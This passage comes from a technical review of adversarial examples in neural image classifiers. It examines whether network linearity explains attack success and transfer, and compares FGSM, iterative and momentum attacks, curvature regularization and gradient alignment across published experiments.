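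Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the proof to ReLU networks of any fixed depth. They found that these networks are vulnerable because the functions they compute "are very close to linear". An attack needs a step of about 1/√n of the image's length, multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially with depth. The proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log d)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d is the width of the widest layer and C is a constant. Even with one hidden layer and C = 1, this number has hundreds of digits, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem for networks of practical size.

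Depth also has to be limited. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random ReLU network can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples. They left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear, and evidence from ExactLine suggests that ordinary trained networks mostly do not.

### Networks that resist attack are usually more linear

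If linearity made networks fragile, training a network to resist attacks should make it less linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried two kinds of robust training. PGD training is adversarial training with an iterative attack, and DiffAI trains a network on guaranteed bounds on its outputs over all perturbed versions of an image. The table shows median ratios, and a ratio above 1 in the last column means the normally trained network had more pieces per unit of length than the robust one.

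| Training | Dataset | FGSM direction ÷ random direction | Normal network ÷ this network, FGSM direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | MNIST | 1.36 | – |
| Normal | CIFAR-10 | 1.78 | – |
| DiffAI | MNIST | 0.98 | 3.05 |
| DiffAI | CIFAR-10 | 1.67 | 3.37 |
| PGD | MNIST | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 1.84 | 1.48 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur summarised this as robust networks having up to five times fewer linear pieces. That figure matches only the upper end of the DiffAI results on CIFAR-10, where a quarter of the ratios were above 4.94. PGD training had a much smaller effect on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it produced networks with slightly more pieces than normal training did. Sotoudeh and Thakur also left open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or only occurs alongside robustness.

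In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks trained on either CIFAR-10 or SVHN and trained each for a few more epochs on adversarial examples. They estimated the curvature of the loss around 100 test images before and after this extra training. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives of the class scores are zero almost everywhere, so they compared gradients a finite distance apart, which is the scale that matters to an attacker. The extra training greatly reduced the curvature and made the decision boundaries flatter in cross-section. On the CIFAR-10 network, a single FGSM step then did nearly as much damage as a 20-step attack, as one would expect when the loss has little curvature.

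They explained the connection by approximating the loss with a quadratic function. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the predicted class, g the gradient at the image and ν the largest curvature in any direction. The smallest perturbation r that fools the network then satisfies

‖r‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

If ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the bound is 1 when the curvature ν is close to zero, 0.5 when ν = 4, and 0.33 when ν = 12. It is exact when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. The two directions were fairly close, with an average cosine of 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. So in an ordinary network, the loss tends to curve upwards in the direction that FGSM takes. It therefore rises faster than the tangent plane predicts, and the non-linearity helps the attacker.

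Some of this curvature comes from the loss function and would be present even in a linear model. The loss of a logistic regression model curves only along its weight vector, the direction of its gradient, and the curvature falls if the weights shrink. So lower loss curvature does not by itself prove that the class scores have become more linear. The flatter decision boundaries and most of the ExactLine counts do not have this problem, and they also suggest that the scores have become more linear.

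Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tested whether low curvature causes robustness. Their method, CURE, trains networks on ordinary images with a penalty on how much the loss gradient changes over a short distance. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
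| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.7% |

The curvature penalty achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training without training the network on any adversarial labels. This is good evidence that reducing curvature helps cause that robustness. Like adversarial training, the penalty greatly reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) measures local linearity with γ, the largest gap between the real loss ℓ(x + δ) and the tangent-plane prediction ℓ(x) + δ · g over all perturbations δ within the budget. For CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, γ was around 0.1 when adversarial training used four or more attack steps, and around 10 when it used one or two. For comparison, a model that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of 2.3.

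They also trained networks with a penalty on γ and on the rise in loss predicted by the gradient. On CIFAR-10, their Wide-ResNet-28-8 had 53.0% accuracy under a strong attack and 51.1% under their strongest one. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network of the same design fell from 54.0% to 48.8%. On ImageNet, their network kept 47% accuracy under attacks with a budget of 4/255. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that if no layer of a network stretches distances, the network's curvature is at most the sum of the layers' curvature bounds. Training can penalise this sum directly.

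### How a linear function can resist attack

A linear function is fragile only if its slope is large compared with the lead of the correct class. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 and the lead is exactly linear in the pixels. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can reduce the lead by at most 8/255 times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If that sum is 750, the lead can fall by 23.5 and the attack succeeds easily. If the sum is 75, the lead can fall by only 2.4, so no allowed perturbation can change the predicted class.

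For the loss, near-linearity forces the slope to be small when the clean loss is small. Suppose a perturbation δ raises the tangent-plane prediction by s. The opposite perturbation lowers it by s, but the real loss cannot go below zero and is within γ of the prediction. So s can be at most ℓ(x) + γ, and the loss after the attack satisfies

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + s + γ ≤ 2ℓ(x) + 2γ.

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 95%, its loss is about 0.05. With γ = 0.1, the loss after any allowed perturbation is at most 0.3, so the correct class keeps a probability of at least 74%. Qin and colleagues derived a related bound under some approximations. They found that penalizing γ alone made networks robust, though adding the gradient term worked better on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

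The same inequality implies that the loss must curve within the budget if a model goes from confidently right to confidently wrong. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 95% to 1%, γ must be at least 2.25. This holds for logistic regression as well as deep networks, so the linear explanation has to be a claim about class scores. FGSM's linear approximation of the loss gives the right direction for logistic regression but can badly underestimate how much the loss will rise.

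Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented their results as the reverse of the 2014 claim that networks are "too linear", but the two claims are mostly about different distances. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a shallow linear model cannot be constant near its training points and still give them different outputs, whereas a network with a hidden layer can. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, but a robust network can be almost flat within the attack budget around each image and change steeply farther away, so it is close to linear locally and far from linear overall. Ordinary training instead leaves steep slopes next to the images, and the curvature there usually makes the attack stronger.

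## Do one-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones, and what would that show?

The linear explanation predicts that one large step should transfer as well as many small ones, but in most early experiments the one-step attack FGSM transferred better than a plain iterative attack. This difference doesn't support the linear explanation, because it exists only when the source model is curved. Later experiments reversed it by giving the iterative attack larger steps, momentum or several source models.

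### Why the two attacks match on a linear model

I-FGSM, the standard iterative attack, starts at the clean image, x₀ = x, and repeats one update T times:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α sign(g(xₜ))).

Here g(xₜ) is the input gradient at the current image and α is the size of each step. The clip operation keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. FGSM takes a single step of size ε. Attackers often set α = ε/T, so that the steps add up to ε. The PGD attack is the same except that it starts from a random point near the image.

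In a two-class linear model, the signs of the gradient g stay the same as the image moves, so T steps of size ε/T add up to ε sign(g), the FGSM perturbation.

On a curved model, the sign of a pixel's gradient can change between steps of an iterative attack. Suppose ε is 16 brightness levels out of 255 and the attack takes ten steps of 1.6. If a pixel's gradient is positive at seven steps and negative at three, the pixel ends only 6.4 levels from where it began, while FGSM would have moved it by 16. *Looking From the Future* (2024) notes that combined sign steps keep their full length only if they are all identical, which happens only on a strictly linear function. I-FGSM perturbations are therefore usually shorter than FGSM ones under the same maximum-norm budget. This puts them at a disadvantage on the target model, where a perturbation's effect depends on its length as well as its direction.

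With more than two classes, one-step and iterative attacks can differ even if every class score is linear. The loss gradient is the average of the classes' weight vectors, weighted by their current probabilities, minus the weight vector of the correct class. Suppose a pixel has a weight of 0 for the correct class, +1 for class A and −1 for class B. If the model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.1, the pixel's gradient is 0.2 and both attacks brighten it. If A has 0.2 and B has 0.6 a few steps later, the gradient is −0.4 and the iterative attack darkens it. A gap between the two attacks can therefore make the class scores look more curved than they are.

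If I-FGSM fools the source more often than FGSM does, the source's loss is curved enough for the extra gradients to matter. I-FGSM will fool the target more often only if the target responds similarly to those extra gradients.

### One step falls short on the source model

Against ordinary ImageNet networks, FGSM fools the source network much less often than an iterative attack does. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM caused an error rate of about 63% to 69% for budgets ε between 2 and 32 brightness levels. An iterative attack fooled the network more than 99% of the time. If the class scores were linear, a step 16 times as long would change them 16 times as much, and FGSM should have fooled the network on many more images. Cubuk and colleagues found that the share of fooled images grew almost in proportion to ε below 0.2, so the linear approximation seems to fail somewhere between 0.2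 and 2.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet networks. A single step towards a randomly chosen wrong class succeeded on the source network less than 3% of the time, and raising ε made it succeed less often. Ten small steps worked well on every network.

Kurakin and colleagues also trained an Inception v3 on one-step adversarial examples. With ε = 16, it correctly classified 73.9% of new one-step examples, compared with 29.5% for an ordinarily trained network, but only 1.5% of examples from the iterative version of the same attack. In a linear model, a defence against one attack would also work against the other. This result is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, though, because one-step training can itself curve the loss. Qin and colleagues measured very large departures from local linearity in networks trained that way.

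*Batch-in-Batch* (2024) uses the gap between one-step and ten-step attacks to gauge how smooth a network's loss is. In two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the ten-step attack's lead over the one-step attack grew during training.

### The transfer tables of Kurakin and colleagues

The same researchers ran the best-known comparison of how the attacks transfer. Besides the two copies of Inception v3, they trained a third with ELU units (which replace the flat half of a ReLU with a curve) and the larger Inception v4. They altered 1,000 test images with ε = 16. The basic iterative attack took 20 steps of one brightness level each, with the total change to each pixel clipped at 16. A second iterative attack took the same number of steps towards the class to which the source model gave the lowest probability.

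The table shows the results from one ordinary copy of Inception v3 to the other.

| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate | Transferred error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| Basic iterative (I-FGSM) | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% |

FGSM transferred better than the basic iterative attack for all twelve pairings of source and target model, by 10 to 21 points in transfer rate and by 1 to 10 points in transferred error rate.

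A rough calculation shows why the gap nearly closes. The source and transferred error rates both probably include the 22% or so of clean images that Inception v3 gets wrong. If so, FGSM newly fooled the source on about 43% of the images, and 56% of those, or 24% of all images, also fooled the target. The basic iterative attack newly fooled the source on about 56% of the images, and 46% of those, or 26% of all images, also fooled the target. So the two attacks fooled both networks about equally often. The iterative attack has a lower transfer rate because it also fooled the source on harder images that rarely fooled the target. FGSM's rate leaves these images out because FGSM failed on them.

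The same calculation for the least-likely-class attack gives about 10% of all images, so this attack really does transfer poorly. It pushes each image towards one particular wrong class, and examples aimed at a chosen class generally transfer poorly.

FGSM has a clearer advantage when measured by top-5 error, which counts a mistake only if the correct class is not among the model's five most probable classes. Between the two copies of Inception v3, the transferred top-5 error rate was 28% for FGSM and 17% for the basic iterative attack, although the iterative attack caused many more top-5 errors on the source model (76% versus 46%). FGSM's perturbations are larger overall because it moves every pixel by the full budget, which could explain its advantage.

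### Overfitting and momentum

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of the source network, though they did not test the idea. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) developed it into an analogy with training, in which an adversarial example is like a model, the source networks are like its training data, and transfer is like generalisation to new data. In this analogy, FGSM underfits because it assumes linearity, which does not hold over a large step. I-FGSM overfits because it follows the gradient greedily into a region where only the source network makes mistakes.

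Their remedy, MI-FGSM, adds momentum, a running total of past gradients:

mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + g(xₜ)/‖g(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(mₜ₊₁).

The total starts at m₀ = 0. Dividing each gradient g by ‖g‖₁, the sum of its absolute entries, stops steps with large gradients from dominating. The method is the same as I-FGSM when μ = 0, and it adds up all the scaled gradients with equal weight when μ = 1. If a pixel's scaled gradients at the first three steps are 3, 2 and −1, I-FGSM reverses direction at the third step, while MI-FGSM with μ = 1 keeps going because the total is still 4. Dong and colleagues tried values of μ from 0 to 2 on Inception v3, and transfer peaked at about 1.

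The table shows transferred error rates for examples built on Inception v3, with ε = 16 and ten steps for the two iterative attacks. Every model classified all 1,000 clean images correctly, so the adversarial perturbations caused all of the errors.

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
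| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Dong and colleagues tested twelve pairings of ordinarily trained networks. I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM in two of them, and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to I-FGSM, transferred better than both in all twelve. Momentum would change nothing on a two-class linear model, because the gradient has the same signs at every step. In some pairings it more than doubled I-FGSM's transfer, which shows how much the gradient's direction varies along the path.

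Dong and colleagues also varied the number of steps from 1 to 10. I-FGSM's transfer declined gradually as the steps increased, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. The cosine between successive perturbations was also higher for MI-FGSM. On a two-class linear model it would be exactly 1 for both. They thought the steadier direction might help the attack escape small regions of error that other models do not share. They also acknowledged that MI-FGSM might transfer better simply because steadier steps cancel less and so produce a longer perturbation.

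Attacking several models at once gives a better test of the overfitting account, because adding models is like adding training data, which should reduce overfitting. Dong and colleagues averaged the class scores of three networks, attacked the average, and tested the examples on a fourth. I-FGSM now transferred better than FGSM to every held-out network. When Inception v3 was held out, its error rates were 45.7% for FGSM, 72.1% for I-FGSM and 87.9% for MI-FGSM. When ResNet-152 was held out, they were 35.9%, 43.5% and 69.6%. Following curvature that three networks share therefore helps an attack transfer much more than following the curvature of one, and exactly linear models would have no curvature to share.

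### Do more steps help or hurt?

Several other experiments support Dong and colleagues' finding that I-FGSM transfers worse as the number of steps grows. Su and colleagues compared 306 pairings of their 18 networks and found that FGSM transferred best, followed by I-FGSM, and that I-FGSM transferred better with fewer steps. Two attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation transferred worst, which is expected if their examples stop just past the source model's decision boundary. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) reports that transfer between Inception v3 and Inception v4 declined as the number of steps rose from 1 to 20, even with momentum.

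Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, found that the iterative attack I-FGSM transferred better than one-step FGSM when it took enough steps. They built examples on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, and transfer improved with more steps. They concluded that I-FGSM's poor transfer came from taking too few steps.

The two sides mostly varied different things. Dong and colleagues and Su and colleagues set the step size to ε/T, which fixed the total distance travelled, so adding steps made each one smaller and gave them more chances to cancel. Zhang, Benz and colleagues held the step size fixed, so adding steps made the path longer. The earlier pixel, whose gradient is positive at 70% of steps, moves a net 6.4 levels in ten steps of 1.6 levels. In 20 steps of 4 levels it would drift 32 levels, but clipping holds it near the limit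 of 16.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between a perturbation's Euclidean length and its transfer, so length explains part of FGSM's early lead. Kurakin and colleagues used 20 steps of one level, which is in the range where shorter length puts iterative attacks at a large disadvantage. In Zhang, Benz and colleagues' tests, the correct class fell only to about 15th on average in the target's ranking of 1,000 classes after 20 steps of one level, but to about 40th after 20 steps of four levels.

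FGSM already moves every pixel by the full budget, so no allowed perturbation is longer. If I-FGSM overtakes it, the direction of the I-FGSM perturbation must suit the target better. That would count against the strong form of the linear explanation, in which the source's gradient at the clean image is the best guide to the direction that other models share, because an attacker would have found a better direction by following the source's curvature for enough steps.

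*LGV* (2022), a paper on a different transfer attack, reports that I-FGSM built on a single network transferred best at about 50 steps for every target. Results for momentum attacks are less consistent. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) combines momentum with random changes to the image. Going from 10 to 50 steps raised its success by 6.9% on average against undefended networks, but against defended ones, success rose and then fell as steps increased. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) finds no benefit from extra steps for MI-FGSM and similar attacks, because the running total of gradients grows too large. Iteration does not seem to inherently harm transfer, but the best number of steps depends on the attack and the target.

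### Gradients near the clean image

Other evidence suggests that most of what transfers between models comes from the first steps. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, built I-FGSM examples on ResNet-18 using one to five steps of size ε/T, and tested them on three other convolutional networks and two transformers. Two steps were enough to fool ResNet-18 every time, but examples from four or more steps transferred worse than FGSM's. They concluded that perturbation directions computed near the clean image transfer better than those computed further away. They attribute this to networks trained on the same images responding similarly to those images but differently to altered ones, which lie outside the training distribution.

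To test this, they made the early steps larger and the later ones smaller, using four different schedules. Transfer improved by about 3 points on average but remained below FGSM's. Under the exponential schedule, each step is about 2.7 times as large as the next, so the first step uses at least 63% of the budget and the later steps together cannot reverse it. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, every pixel therefore ends up on the same side of its original value as it would under FGSM, but often closer to that value. These perturbations still transferred worse than FGSM's, which suggests that their smaller changes reduced transfer.

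Zhang, Liu and colleagues then designed an attack that uses one copy of the image to collect gradients and another to apply them. The steps grow instead of shrinking, so the first copy's early steps are small and it collects many gradients close to the clean image. The second copy moves by the sign of the average of all the gradients collected so far. Adding this method to existing attacks improved their transfer. Momentum probably helps for a similar reason, because with μ = 1 the gradient at the clean image counts as much at the last step as at the first.

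These results are the most favourable to the linear explanation in this group of experiments. They fit its claim that separately trained models have similar gradients at ordinary images. However, they could occur even if none of the models were linear over the whole perturbation budget, and the steady loss of transfer along the path suggests that the models are not.

### How current attacks compare

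In their 2026 transfer benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred attacks through the same test. The table shows transferred error rates for examples built on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, using ten steps for the iterative attacks. The last column averages the rates over all seven other ordinarily trained networks, four of which are transformers or contain transformer layers.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | Average of seven targets |
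|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 28.5% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 34.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 86.7% |

On all seven targets, FGSM still transfers better than I-FGSM with steps of ε/T. Most of this gap disappears in the benchmark's averages (30.3% against 27.7%) because they include the source network, which I-FGSM almost always fools. Wang and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's weakness to overfitting, but the step size probably matters too. Using ResNet-50 as the source and 20 steps of four levels each, Zhang, Benz and colleagues recorded transferred error rates of 76.4% on VGG-16 and 34.8% on Inception v3, about twice the benchmark's I-FGSM figures. They may have used different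 versions of the networks, so step size may not explain all of the difference.

The two strongest attacks in the table use gradients from many points around the current image. VMI-FGSM adjusts each gradient towards the average gradient over a neighbourhood. MEF searches for flat maxima, where the loss is also high at neighbouring points. Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood gives the gradient of a blurred loss, in which small bumps specific to the source model tend to cancel. Other attacks smooth the source model itself, for example by computing the gradient as if its ReLU units were linear.

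Blurring the loss makes it closer to linear over short distances, but the success of attacks that do this does not confirm the linear explanation. They still recompute the gradient at every step and gain a great deal from doing so. FGSM, which relies entirely on the tangent plane at the clean image, fooled the seven targets 28.5% of the time, while MEF fooled them 86.7% of the time with the same budget. Most of the transfer possible from ResNet-50 at this budget therefore depends on structure that the tangent plane misses. FGSM's true share could be even lower, because some of its 28.5% may be images the targets misclassified without any attack.

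FGSM remains a reasonable choice against some unfamiliar targets. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested 180 combinations of attack settings on four commercial image-recognition platforms. Transfer attacks did poorly on average, and the paper recommends FGSM for attacking object classification. In malware detection, *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) found that FGSM examples built on a neural network had an average transfer score 19.4% higher than PGD examples when tested on a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The paper attributes this to PGD overfitting to the network's local curvature.

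A random forest is no more linear than the decision tree Papernot and colleagues attacked, so FGSM's success on a target is weak evidence that the target is linear.

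## Do separately trained networks have the same adversarial directions?

If models trained for the same task learn similar weights, their input gradients at the same image should point in similar directions. Researchers can check this by computing the cosine between the two gradients. For large ImageNet networks the cosines are close to zero, yet examples with large perturbations still transfer between them. A likely reason is that a network's gradient at a single point is mostly noise specific to that network, plus a small component that other networks share.

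### Five ImageNet networks with nearly orthogonal gradients

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, compared ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly, so every later error comes from the perturbation. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was 0.03 or 0.04 for a pair of ResNets, 0.02 for VGG-16 paired with any other network, and 0.01 for GoogLeNet paired with a ResNet. These values are 4 to 15 times the typical cosine between random directions (about 0.0026), so the gradients align more than chance would produce, but they are still nearly orthogonal. Liu and colleagues concluded that the 2014 account, in which perturbations align with the weights that models have in common, does not hold for ImageNet networks.

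They then built adversarial examples by taking one step along the gradient itself instead of its sign. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 23.5 per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale, which is larger than the common budget of 16. The source networks misclassified 95% to 99% of these examples, and the other networks misclassified 75% to 93%. Random noise of the same size caused errors on only 14% to 33% of images. FGSM examples of about that size transferred somewhat less well, with error rates of 54% to 92%.

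Small perturbations transferred less well. An iterative optimiser fooled each source network on every image with a change of only 1.2 to 1.6 per pixel, but those examples caused errors of 0% to 16% in the other networks, about 8% on average. Noise four times as large still caused fewer errors, under 3%.

### Can a long step make up for a small cosine?

In the transfer condition for linear models, the step size is multiplied by the cosine. With a cosine of 0.02, a step of 23.5 per pixel affects the target as much as a direct attack of about 0.5 per pixel.

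That is small, but it is enough for some images. Cubuk and colleagues found that a direct attack of 0.2 already lowered the accuracy of ImageNet models by 10 to 25 points. If the damage grew in proportion, an attack of 0.5 would cause errors on very roughly a quarter to a half of images. This is only a rough guide, because the networks and the type of step were different. Still, the linear condition seems to account for a good share, but not all, of the 75% to 93% transfer that Liu and colleagues measured.

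It does worse at predicting which source works best. The table shows one-step examples tested on ResNet-152. The third column is the cosine multiplied by the step size.

| Source | Cosine with ResNet-152's gradient | Equivalent direct attack, per pixel | ResNet-152's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 75% |
| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 80% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.01 | 0.23 | 75% |

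The target is the same in every row, so differences in fragility between targets cannot affect the comparison. The equivalent attack is four times as strong in the first row as in the last, but the error rate is only six points higher. With 100 images, a six-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The likely reason is that the target's gradient at the clean image describes its behaviour only nearby, and a change of 23.5 per pixel goes far beyond that. Liu and colleagues moved one image along VGG-16's gradient and recorded how ResNet-152 classified it. As the step grew, ResNet-152 went from right to wrong and back more than once, with its errors falling into four separate intervals, whereas a linear model that became wrong would stay wrong. They also found that moving the image backwards along VGG-16's gradient reached the networks' boundaries much sooner than moving in a random direction.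 If the boundaries were flat, moving backwards would make the correct class more secure and never reach them.

### Aligned boundaries and the failure of targeted attacks

To compare the networks over longer distances, Liu and colleagues plotted the predictions of five networks on a plane through one photograph, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random perpendicular direction as the other. The regions where the networks gave the correct answer had similar outlines, narrow along the gradient and wide along the random direction. Only VGG-16 had a small hole in its correct region, near the photograph, where it gave a wrong answer. An attack that stops at the nearest error could land in this hole and fail to transfer, as most of the smallest perturbations did.

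The aligned outlines are weaker evidence than they look. Liu and colleagues already knew that one direction in the plane transferred, so finding that every network's region is narrow along it adds little to the transfer result. The plot also covers only one photograph.

Far from the photograph, the networks gave different wrong answers. The plane contained between 9 and 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, depending on the network, so an attacker restricted to it could not have reached the others. This helps to explain why one-step targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong class, usually failed. Liu and colleagues found that only about 1% succeeded even on the source network, and larger perturbations didn't help. If a network's class scores were linear and the weight vectors of different classes roughly unrelated, a long enough step towards a class would make the network predict that class.

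An iterative optimiser reached the chosen class on the source network every time, with a change of about 23 per pixel, but other networks assigned that class to only 0% to 4% of the examples. This result counts against the idea that networks learn similar weights for each class, because a change that pushes one network towards "window screen" should then push another towards it too. It is weaker evidence against the linear transfer condition, which predicts that targeted examples will transfer badly when the cosine is small, because the boundary of one particular class usually lies further away than the nearest boundary.

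Networks share some directions that push an image toward a chosen class, but following one network's gradient does not find them. Liu and colleagues attacked four networks together, with a change of about 30 per pixel, and tested the resulting examples on a fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen class for 38% to 46% of examples if it was a ResNet, 24% if it was VGG-16 and 11% if it was GoogLeNet. The ResNet rates are probably higher partly because two of the four attacked networks were also ResNets.

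Untargeted examples did better on a related test, which measured how often two networks agreed on the wrong class. Among examples built on VGG-16 that fooled both networks in a pair, the two gave the same wrong answer 13% to 43% of the time, out of 999 possible wrong classes. Some of this agreement could arise because networks predict certain wrong classes often, since "jigsaw puzzle" made up 15% of VGG-16's errors and 12% of ResNet-50's. But if their errors were independent, these tendencies would make the two networks agree at most about 4% of the time, and they agreed 23% of the time. Visual similarity between classes may account for some of the rest, and Liu and colleagues did not control for it.

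### A shared component hidden in noise

If gradients are almost orthogonal and examples still transfer, the gradient at a single point may be a poor measure of what two networks have in common. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the source's gradient contains rapid local fluctuations, which hide a smoother slope that other accurate networks share. They recovered the smoother slope by averaging gradients around the image:

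G(x) = the average of g(x + ξ) over random noise ξ,

where each pixel's noise has a standard deviation of 15 brightness levels.

They tested this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and two pairs of networks, one within the VGG family and one with DenseNet-121 as the source and VGG-13 as the target. For both pairs, averaging the source gradient over noisy copies of the image raised its cosine similarity with the target's ordinary gradient, and the similarity rose steadily with the number of copies.

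They also split ResNet-34's gradient at one image into its averaged direction and the remainder at right angles to it. A small step in either direction changed ResNet-34's prediction. On DenseNet-121, a small step along the averaged direction changed the prediction, but even a large step along the remainder did not. ResNet-34's sensitivity to the remainder was therefore specific to that network. This result, like the anemone fish example, comes from a single image.

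A simple calculation shows how the account could reconcile the findings of Liu and colleagues. Suppose two networks have gradients s + a and s + b, where s is a shared slope of length 1, and a and b are unrelated fluctuations of length 7. The cosine between the gradients is 1/(1 + 49), or 0.02, the typical value for the ImageNet networks. If an attacker averages the source's gradient over 100 points with independent fluctuations, the cosine rises to about 0.12. More averaging cannot raise it above 0.14, because the target's fluctuations remain.

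Now suppose that the fluctuations change quickly as the image moves, while s stays the same. Over a long step along the source's gradient, the target's fluctuations raise the loss about as often as they lower it, so the net gain comes from s and is 1/7.07, or 0.14, per unit of length. A long step along the target's own gradient raises the loss steeply at first, because it initially follows b, but once the fluctuations have changed, it also gains only 0.14 per unit. A transferred one-step example can therefore do nearly as much damage as a direct one, even though the cosine is 0.02. Liu and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with error rates of 75% to 93% for transferred examples and 95% to 99% for direct ones. Nobody has measured the two components in their networks, so the numbers in this example only illustrate the mechanism.

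The account keeps part of the linear explanation, since *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed something close to a slope that is determined by the data and learned by different networks. But that slope is an average over a region about as wide as the attack, and the tangent plane at the clean image mostly reflects something other than this shared slope. *Adversarial Example Decomposition* (2018) restates the hypothesis as a split between a component that depends on the network's random starting weights and one that depends on the data, with the data-dependent component responsible for most of the transfer. The paper further divides the perturbation into parts due to the architecture, the data and noise.

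### Why transfer can run one way

Wu and colleagues objected to any explanation based on similarity between models, because transfer, unlike similarity, can differ by direction. In an iterative attack with a budget of 15 levels, examples built on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while examples built on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time.

The objection is incomplete without ruling out a difference in fragility, which was enough to make transfer one-way between the tilted and untilted linear classifiers. Fragility does not seem to explain this pair, though. Examples built on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-13 58.0% of the time and DenseNet-121 49.2% of the time, so VGG-13 is only slightly easier to fool. It is mainly a poor source of transferable examples, and those built on it also fooled ResNet-101 only 10.8% of the time.

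The shared-plus-noise account can accommodate this. If the target's gradient fluctuations cancel over a long step, only the source's fluctuations waste part of the perturbation, so a network with an unusually noisy gradient would be a poor source but not a hard target. Averaging the gradient should then help most when such a network is the source. Wu and colleagues replaced the gradient in an iterative attack with an averaged one, keeping the total at 100 gradient computations. Success against ResNet-152 rose from 14.3% to 33.5% for examples built on VGG-13, and from 50.1% to 80.6% for examples built on DenseNet-121. VGG-13 gained proportionally more, as expected, but remained a much worse source, so noise is probably not the only reason its examples transfer poorly. Without averaging, examples built on either VGG-13 or VGG-16 fooled the other about 91% of the time, which suggests that part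 of what VGG networks share is specific to their design.

### Does gradient alignment predict transfer?

The ImageNet cosines are too small and too similar to settle whether adversarial examples transfer better between models with better-aligned gradients. Demontis and colleagues had a wider range of cosines because they used simpler models on smaller problems. For each pair of source and target models, they measured the cosine between the gradients on unaltered digits, 8s against 9s, and compared it with two outcomes. The first was the correlation between the perturbation built on the source and the one an attacker would have built on the target. The second was the target's error on transferred examples divided by its error under direct attack, which corresponds to the quantity the cosine should predict. Both rose with the cosine, and both relationships were statistically significant. They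 found the same pattern in the DREBIN malware data, where the attacker could add features to an app but not remove them.

The error rate also depends on the size of the target's gradient. Within one learning method, strong regularisation made that gradient smaller and lowered the error under attack. Demontis and colleagues also measured how much a source's loss at a given image changed when they trained the source on a different sample of data. Sources whose loss varied more produced examples that transferred worse. This is the same idea as the fluctuations Wu and colleagues described, but across training sets. Part of what the attack exploits depends on which data the source happened to be trained on.

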